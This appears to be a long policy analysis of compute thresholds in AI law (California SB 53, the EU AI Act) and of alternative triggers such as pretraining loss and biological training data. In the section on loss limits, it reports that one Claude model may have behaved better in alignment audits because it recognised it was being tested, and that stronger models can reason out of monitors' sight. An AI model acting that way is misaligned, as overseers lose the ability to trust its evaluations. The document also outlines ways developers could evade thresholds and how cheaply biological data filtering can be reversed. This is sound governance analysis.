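No California agency can change the 10²⁶ threshold or the revenue floor by regulation, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Legislators removed this provision. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this review to the risk that more efficient training will produce dangerous models below the threshold.

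The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the official page on the review, lists five things the department must take into account:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and public bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to decide who is covered
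- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

Simplicity and early notice favour a compute threshold. The last consideration is harder to reconcile with the present rule, because California has no way to check a compute figure from outside. A revenue floor is easier to check, at least for listed companies with audited accounts. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026. If it gives the five considerations equal weight, it will probably keep a compute threshold and look for a way to verify compute figures, perhaps adding a second trigger for models the threshold misses.

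### Who checks the count

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also co-wrote the 2025 expert report, so the account is sympathetic. Singer and colleagues describe the law as a way to produce evidence, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose how it works, and government bodies verify their claims. They warn that early decisions will shape California's approach for years, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also conclude that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

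Verification under this arrangement is currently weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports this criticism, starting with the compute threshold. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state how much compute it used. The public transparency report doesn't have to include the figure, and a company that decides it is below 10²⁶ doesn't have to explain why. In the EU, by contrast, a provider that crosses the EU's threshold must notify the Commission.

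Whistleblowers may not fill the gap. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster, and so knows the real count, might not qualify. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections at all.

An earlier version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need. But only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, so a company that has wrongly placed itself below the line won't have one. New York has a simpler remedy, because its statute lets the new office decide what information the disclosure statement must contain. The office could ask for each model's training compute, though it would still have to find the companies that failed to file.

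For now, outsiders have to guess which models cross the line. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

Cloud companies hold the best existing evidence. Their billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of check as usable today. The check fails when a developer owns its data centres or divides its work among several providers. Software can also recognise training from patterns of power and network use, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests on cooperative systems. Even at that accuracy, false alarms could outnumber correct detections. If 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs were AI training, and the software was 95 per cent accurate on both kinds of job, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Researchers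 have not systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

Other checks have similar limits. Identity checks on cloud customers are feasible soon, but a customer turned away by one provider can go to another. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a language model or simulating the climate. A meter on the chip would measure computation much more directly. NVIDIA's H100 chips already count operations, but NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging, and they offer little protection against tampering. Purpose-built meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely, so regulators could not rely on them until well into the 2030s.

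### Training spread over many sites

Ball argues in his essay that the problem will get worse. He objects to compute thresholds in general because they become both too broad and too narrow. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies, so lawmakers have to raise it. But as training gets more efficient, smaller models gain the abilities that originally worried lawmakers. He notes that 8-billion-parameter models matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release.

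A developer may be able to conceal the full scale of a training run by decentralising it across several data centres. Ball had in mind proposals, including one in SB 1047, to make cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent enough computing to train a covered model. Evaders can work out from such a rule how much they can rent at each site without drawing attention. Ball also argues that almost everyone in the field has a legitimate reason to make decentralised training work. Large companies want to spread their demand for electricity, universities want to pool their chips, and Chinese developers need to make the most of limited hardware.

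Ball doubts that frontier training will ever run on millions of home computers, and says nobody knows whether a run can span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip. He worries mainly about some less visible actor, and not much about OpenAI or the other leading companies.

Transformer's article replies that a secret frontier run is "vanishingly unlikely". A company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of eventually being caught. This argument is persuasive about the largest developers, which have thousands of employees and a lot to lose.

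The reply is less persuasive close to the line, because a run just above 10²⁶ can cost well under $100 million, and the price falls as hardware improves. The reply also assumes that a developer would have to lie. Under SB 53 a company can say nothing, since the state does not ask for the figure. A company that leaves out the compute it spent on generated data might not be breaking the law.

Ball's argument is more about detection than coverage. If a developer splits 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally among four sites, each site performs only 3 × 10²⁵, but the model is still a frontier model under all three state laws. Decentralised training therefore doesn't change the legal definition, but it makes it harder to check whether a model meets it, especially through billing records and identity checks. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring providers to pool their records, though customers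 would lose some privacy. For now, evasion seems more likely to come from a known company counting its operations in its own favour than from an unknown company hiding a training run.

### Heavier duties

Developers have little incentive to evade the 10²⁶ threshold at the moment, because staying below it saves them only some paperwork and publicity, which is hardly worth a scandal. Stricter rules could increase that incentive. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California dated 18 November 2026, recommends baseline safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. It also proposes letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, which brings back a version of SB 1047's most controversial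 idea.

These recommendations are not yet law. Newsom's office wants the baseline standards to bind all AI companies, so the lightest duties might no longer depend on compute. If lawmakers tie the heavier duties to 10²⁶, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ will have a much stronger reason to shrink it or count its compute differently. Newsom's 2024 objection will also be stronger, because a small but dangerous model would then be exempt from shutdown orders as well as reporting requirements.

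## Strong models trained on less compute than the laws assume

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters, but most of them sit in separate groups ("experts"), and only a few groups work on any one token. About 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Idle parameters cost almost no computation, so the usual formula takes only the active ones:

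6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the one in American state laws. (Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model in the EU's strictest tier.) Llama 3.1 405B took nearly twelve times as much compute but scored lower in Hobbhahn and colleagues' test, so the EU's compute threshold covers only the weaker of these two models.

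### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026 is harder to dismiss as an exception than DeepSeek-V3, which came from a company short of chips. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and his co-founder Sam McCandlish both said that most of the 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, adds McCandlish's later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run.

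Anthropic did not say how much compute any single model took or which models fall below the line. Its strongest released model, Fable 5.2, may be above it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less. Nesov had earlier estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so if the new guess is right, the old one was at least three times too high. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's figure includes the compute used to generate artificial training data, which the EU counts.

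The missing names matter because the state laws attach some duties to the developer and others to the model. If Nesov is right about Fable, Anthropic must publish a safety framework in any case, but it does not have to publish a release report for a Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or cover that model in its framework. (The EU's strictest tier would still include it.) A company that kept every run below 10²⁶ FLOP would have no duties under the state laws. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay among the leaders without any run above 10²⁶, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

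According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold has already left one incident outside regulation, involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

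### Better algorithms and better data

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Some of the gains come from model design and training procedure, but many come from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two. They took a public model recipe and a public training dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

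If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is probably too low for frontier models, because Patel and Han could test only public methods in small runs, and many improvements help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers: a mixture-of-experts design might save a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but be four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

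In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) worked from the results of real models instead. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have seldom taken the same tests. The researchers used the overlaps between the tests that different models had taken to put every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. They estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

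The time a fixed threshold takes to lose a factor of ten follows from the yearly rate *r*:

months = 12 × ln 10 ÷ ln *r*

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to lose a factor of ten | Compute needed after three years for what once took 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.5-fold (halving every nine months) | 30 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
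| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 44 months | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

The 10²⁶ figure is a little over three years old, so the last column roughly shows where it stands now. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the ability that officials associated with 10²⁶ FLOP now takes less than a sixth of that compute. At the fastest rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 today with about 9 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The 9 × 10²² estimate is shaky, since nobody knows whether one rate holds for every ability and every scale.

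### Reinforcement learning after the main run

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining (the main run, in which a model learns to predict text) took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to an article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. A computing operation used for reinforcement learning can add far more ability than one used for further pretraining.

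The article's main example is a pair of OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 50 per cent on difficult mathematics problems. o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o, scored 77 and 95 per cent at its high setting. The article estimates that o1's extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. Part of o1's gain came from thinking longer when answering questions rather than from training.

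DeepSeek built R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3, which raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 10 to 71 per cent. This training used roughly a fifth of the compute of V3's pretraining. Pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so reinforcement learning added about 6.6 × 10²³, bringing the total to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still well below both legal thresholds.

Figures in Kaplan's article, as 机器之心 reports them, show the same effect in more models. The loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins, and lower is better. The AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

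| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two Claude models released in June and August 2026, are less than five points apart. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data, so the two companies' losses are not comparable.

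Developers may not keep getting gains like these from so little compute. According to the Epoch AI article, compute for reasoning training is growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute is growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at a tenth of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every five months, it would catch up in about seven months. The EU and the states both count reinforcement learning, so scaling it up this far would raise a developer's total. But Anthropic's figures already include reinforcement learning, and most of its 2026 models are still below 10²⁶.

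Some of the compute behind reinforcement learning is never counted in a model's training total. Developers train reward models to grade a model's answers, and may have to generate millions of answers to do so. OpenAI researchers gave such graders much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU exempts the compute used for reward models, and the state laws do not mention it. Developers also use models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and it is hard to say how much of that compute should count toward the model that later trains in them.

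### More computation at the time of use

A trained model can also do better if it spends longer on a question, makes several attempts or uses tools. The computation this takes is called inference, and a training threshold doesn't count it.

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. For DeepSeek-V3 that is 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 7.4 × 10¹³. If a user has it make 100 attempts, each with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is 7.4 × 10¹⁷, ten thousand times as much. That is less than a four-millionth of the training compute, and about what one A100 chip performs in 40 minutes at full speed. A user can therefore cheaply increase the compute spent on a question by a large factor without changing the model's legal status.

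Tools have a similar effect. The Epoch AI article notes that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without, and that Anthropic's Claude Code made Claude far better at programming by giving it access to files and other software. A developer can improve such tools for years after training ends, and a regulator could not have predicted these gains from the model's training compute when the model was new.

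It is hard to tell how much of the recent progress comes from inference and how much from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. But in a separate analysis, it notes that developers adopted longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more inference within the same few months. One of the four measures in that analysis, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, possibly because the benchmark allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. The exact split hardly matters for a compute threshold, since both weaken the link between training compute and what a user can get a model to do.

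### Pretraining loss as a trigger

If efficient training is the problem, a rule could measure the result of pretraining instead of its size. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go on. The limits are meant as stopping points, not legal triggers, but lawmakers could use the same measurements to decide which models a law covers.

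To measure loss, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November, 机器之心 reports.

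How soon OpenAI reaches a loss of 0.70 depends on which trend continues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data from 13 models tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Starting from 0.732, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the newer rate, or about a year and a half at the older one.

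The bend in the line may be a one-off catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. But gw's account cannot explain why Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026. They stayed at 0.279 for three models in a row, then fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April and 0.225 for an internal model in November.

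Loss has several advantages over compute as a regulatory trigger. It falls when algorithms and data improve, so a developer who trains efficiently is not exempt. It can be measured before reinforcement learning starts, which is earlier than any test of the finished model. It can also keep falling long after models can answer the hardest questions on ordinary benchmarks.

The table of losses and scores illustrates Kaplan's main objection. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. He also argues that developers could easily make loss worse on purpose. They normally take smaller and smaller steps towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could skip part of that stage to stay within the limit, then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. Customers would not notice, because they don't choose models by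 pretraining loss. To lower a capability score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test, and Kaplan thinks auditors would find the cheating more easily.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, however capable it was. An auditor would spot this at once, but might have trouble with a developer that changed its training objective for reasons it could defend.

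Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if two models have the same total loss of 1,200 on a passage, but one divides it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. A regulator could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared, secret text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce such a text fairly easily. Leaks would matter less than they do for benchmarks, because a model that had seen the text would have a lower loss and be more likely to fall under the rule.

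Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores. Of four recent models in Anthropic's automated audits, Haiku 5.5 had the weakest pretraining and the worst score for misaligned behaviour (3.19), while Fable 5.2 had the strongest pretraining and the best score (2.67). The evidence is thin, and Fable 5.2 may simply have behaved better for the audit, since it also showed the most signs of knowing that it was being tested. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretraining also lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it.

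Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as one part of a larger scheme. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, then use them all at once when it lifted. This worry mostly disappears if crossing the threshold only triggers duties, because a developer can cross it whenever it accepts them. Such a trigger would still miss capabilities gained through reinforcement learning. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

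### Hooker's critique and two replies

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, that nobody can predict well which abilities appear at which scale, and that the thresholds then in use would probably fail to reduce risk. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023 that much smaller models such as Llama 3 8B soon outperformed. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much.

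Her first claim has held up well. DeepSeek-V3 appeared within months, and Anthropic has confirmed the pattern at the frontier. Pachocki's view supports the second claim, since he expects transformative abilities at a particular level of loss but says he does not know what they will be. It is harder to judge whether the thresholds fail to reduce risk, because that also depends on the duties they trigger.

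Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that governments can update them. Heim and Koessler always wanted regulators to do so and to add other metrics. Hooker also preferred thresholds that change with the field, so the disagreement is partly about whether governments will make the changes. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, a legislature would have to divide its threshold by ten every 15 months to keep catching models with that ability. California's legislature adopted 10²⁶ two years after Biden's order and has not changed it since. The Epoch AI article adds that updates would be enough only if pretraining alone had improved. When the whole training process changes, two models trained with the same total compute can differ widely, and no single threshold separates them properly.

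The stronger reply is that a threshold only needs to catch the leading developers. They benefit from efficiency gains too, and tend to use the saved compute to train a better model. The Epoch AI writers expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute, and would use a threshold as a first filter. Nesov's guesses fit this view. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

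Anthropic's disclosure seriously weakens this reply but doesn't quite refute it. At least some models were below the 10²⁶ threshold when they advanced the frontier, and a rule meant to cover leaders should have covered them. But if Anthropic trained its strongest models above the threshold, the state laws still apply to the company. The reply therefore works better for duties imposed on a developer as a whole than for duties imposed on each model.

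### What a lower line would catch

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would cover every Claude model trained with compute between those two amounts, but not DeepSeek-V3. To cover DeepSeek-V3, a legislature would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the lower threshold would cover about three times as many models as the higher one at the end of 2026, but only twice as many at the end of 2028, because more of the new models would exceed both by then. Their method implies a similar number of new models in every tenfold band of compute. If that also holds below 10²⁵, a threshold of 10²⁴ would add at least about 50 more models by the end of 2026.

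Epoch AI warns that models far behind the frontier are less likely to be notable or publicly documented, so the forecast probably misses more models at lower thresholds. A regulator that lowered its threshold would probably find more models than the forecast counted.

The number of companies would grow more slowly than the number of models, because the developers above the state laws' revenue floor release many models each. With that floor in place, a 10²⁵ threshold would mostly produce more reports from firms that already write them. It would change little for a small company with an efficient model, which might cross the new threshold and still owe only the basic disclosures.

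## A trigger based on biological training data

A lower compute threshold for all models would cover many harmless ones. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 Biden order that set the 10²⁶ threshold, applied a lower one only to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". It required reports on any such model trained with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold (Federal Register, 2023). Biological sequences are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. A model can learn from them much as a chatbot learns from text, and scientists use such models to design drugs and study disease.

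The trigger depended on both the data and the compute used to train a model, because the data determined which compute threshold applied. A company above either threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the model did in safety tests. Both thresholds were meant to apply until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, and both lapsed when President Trump revoked the order.

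### Why biology had a lower threshold

The order did not explain the lower figure, but the likely reason is that biology models were small, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed all of them. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, an analysis from soon after the order, covers nearly a hundred of these models. Only xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model, was above 10²³ FLOP. It took about 6 × 10²³, roughly the scale of GPT-3, which was three years older. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the 10²³ threshold.

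Small models can still be a worry. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argues that specialised tools may pose greater biological risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy. Developers release most of these models with open weights and cannot recall them once people have downloaded them, so a duty that starts before release is more useful here than for a chatbot that stays on its developer's servers.

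### What counts as "primarily"

The order did not say how to measure whether a model's training data was primarily biological. The natural reading is that more than half of it had to be, which left a large gap in coverage. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, partly on protein and gene databases. Most of its training data was text, so the lower threshold probably did not apply.

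A larger model could train on far more biological data and still avoid the trigger. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about seven billion distinct protein sequences, and that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically uses around ten trillion tokens of training data. If the average protein is 300 letters long and each letter is one token, all seven billion sequences come to 2.1 trillion tokens, or about a fifth of the model's training data.

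There is now a real example of this. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) tested how well models could predict the next letter of little-studied bacterial proteins when given the start. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein model in the comparison, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched one of the largest. Both failed when Tu shuffled the letters, and both could predict proteins that first became public after their training ended, so they had not just memorised the answers. OpenAI's latest models showed no such ability. Proteins are surely a minority of Claude's training data, so only the order's general threshold could apply to these models, even if the order were still in force.

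A developer could also have escaped the rule by deliberately diluting its data. Suppose a 40-billion-parameter model learns from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, one token each. Adding 9.4 trillion tokens of ordinary text would bring the DNA to just under half of the data. It would also double the training compute to about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still far below 10²⁶. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the extra computing would cost about $1.6 million. If regulators counted characters instead of tokens, a quarter as much text would be enough, since a text token is about four characters long.

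### Evo 2 under the order and under EU law

The invented model has the dimensions of a real one. Evo 2 is a DNA model led by the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. It has 40 billion parameters, according to BioAtlas' *Genome-scale generative biology* (2026), and Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* puts its training data at over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The usual formula gives:

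6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Evo 2's training compute was 22 times the order's biological threshold, and all of its training data was biological. But Arc released the model in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. Even under the order, Arc might have been able to argue that it didn't have to report the model, because that duty fell on "companies", while the duty to report large computing clusters also covered individuals and other organisations.

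Evo 2's training compute is less than a quarter of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and about a forty-fifth of the threshold in American state laws. Five times as much compute would pass the EU threshold, but Evo 2 would probably still fall outside the EU's strictest tier, because a model that reads and writes DNA is hard to describe as general-purpose. For the same reason, the Commission probably could not designate it individually.

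Evo 2's developers left some viral sequences out of the training data to make the model less useful for harm, although no law required them to. They then checked the effect, and ScienceBlog reports that the model did poorly on the missing kinds of sequence, on some tasks no better than chance.

Later assessments find that the precaution works but that its effect may not last. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which some of them trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had left out. The model recovered some of the missing ability. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied the same precaution in another family of models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering lowered performance on viral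 proteins while largely preserving it on others, and this effect grew with model size. Further training on the removed data restored the lost performance, for about $80 in computing for the largest models. The cost rose with model size, so it would presumably be higher for Evo 2, which is 13 times as large as the largest of these models.

This weakens a common argument for open release. The British government's AI Security Institute summarizes the study in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) and notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason that publishing a model's weights is safe.

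### Deep Ignorance

Filtering has lasted better in text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full dataset and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others. A program flagged the roughly 8 per cent of documents in the main dataset that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document. The milder one did the same for most of training, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute.

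The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, against 25 per cent for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder format in which the model is never shown the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge did not decline.

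O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, whereas several hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after training. The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, though, and the researchers concede that an attacker who could do this much could easily do more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The benchmark and text collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

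When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as any other model. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no defence they tried worked against further training and supplied documents combined. The models were also small and not competitive even for their size, and multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of whether a model could help with real laboratory work.

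The text and protein studies differ on how long the effects of filtering last, perhaps because recalling facts and predicting sequences are different skills. Both show that training data strongly affects what a model can do, which is the assumption behind a data trigger. They also suggest that someone trying to reverse a filter needs the data more than the computing power, which is a reason to control who can get the data.

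### Tiers of sensitive data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose such controls. They sort data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type is likely to help a model gain dangerous abilities. The lowest level holds the vast majority of biological data.

| Level | Condition for access | Examples of technical controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | Access logs and download limits |
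| BDL-2 | Verified identity | Hardware keys, and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | Approval of the intended use | Work inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Screening in advance | The same, with facial recognition and records of the data's origin |

In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff check whatever leaves. Anyone who trained a model there on the most hazardous data could not take the raw weights away. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, though not for large AI training runs.

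The rules would cover only new data and would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write them. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear definitions because earlier American rules had scientists decide whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", which left too much to judgement. Their own draft uses the same phrase to define its tiers, but they say the board would have to turn it into specific data types and quantities.

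More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general aim of controlling such data. A 2026 blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, raises the worry that the tiers might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That should help once officials recognise an outbreak, but research could still be slow in the first weeks.

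The proposal regulates access to data, not the models that learn from it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would add similar tiers for the finished tools, with checks on who may use them. The data levels could also support a better trigger than the one in Biden's order. A law could cover any model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data, regardless of how much of its training data that was or how little compute it used. Nobody would have to interpret "primarily", and regulators could check the access logs to see which developers had used the data.

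### What current rules do instead

No such law exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, lists no federal rule under which a developer's duties depend on biological training data. A White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk research does not cover purely computational work, including model development, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. Another White House policy, from November, requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must check both customers and orders. Both policies are mainly meant to stop a dangerous design from becoming a physical organism. This approach works no matter which model produced the design, but a laboratory could train a larger version of Evo 2 without telling the federal government.

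The EU comes slightly closer to such a trigger, since the quality and size of the training data are among its seven criteria for placing a general-purpose model in the strictest tier. These factors are not enough on their own, however. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that providers in that tier must assess and reduce biological risks but have wide discretion over how they do it.

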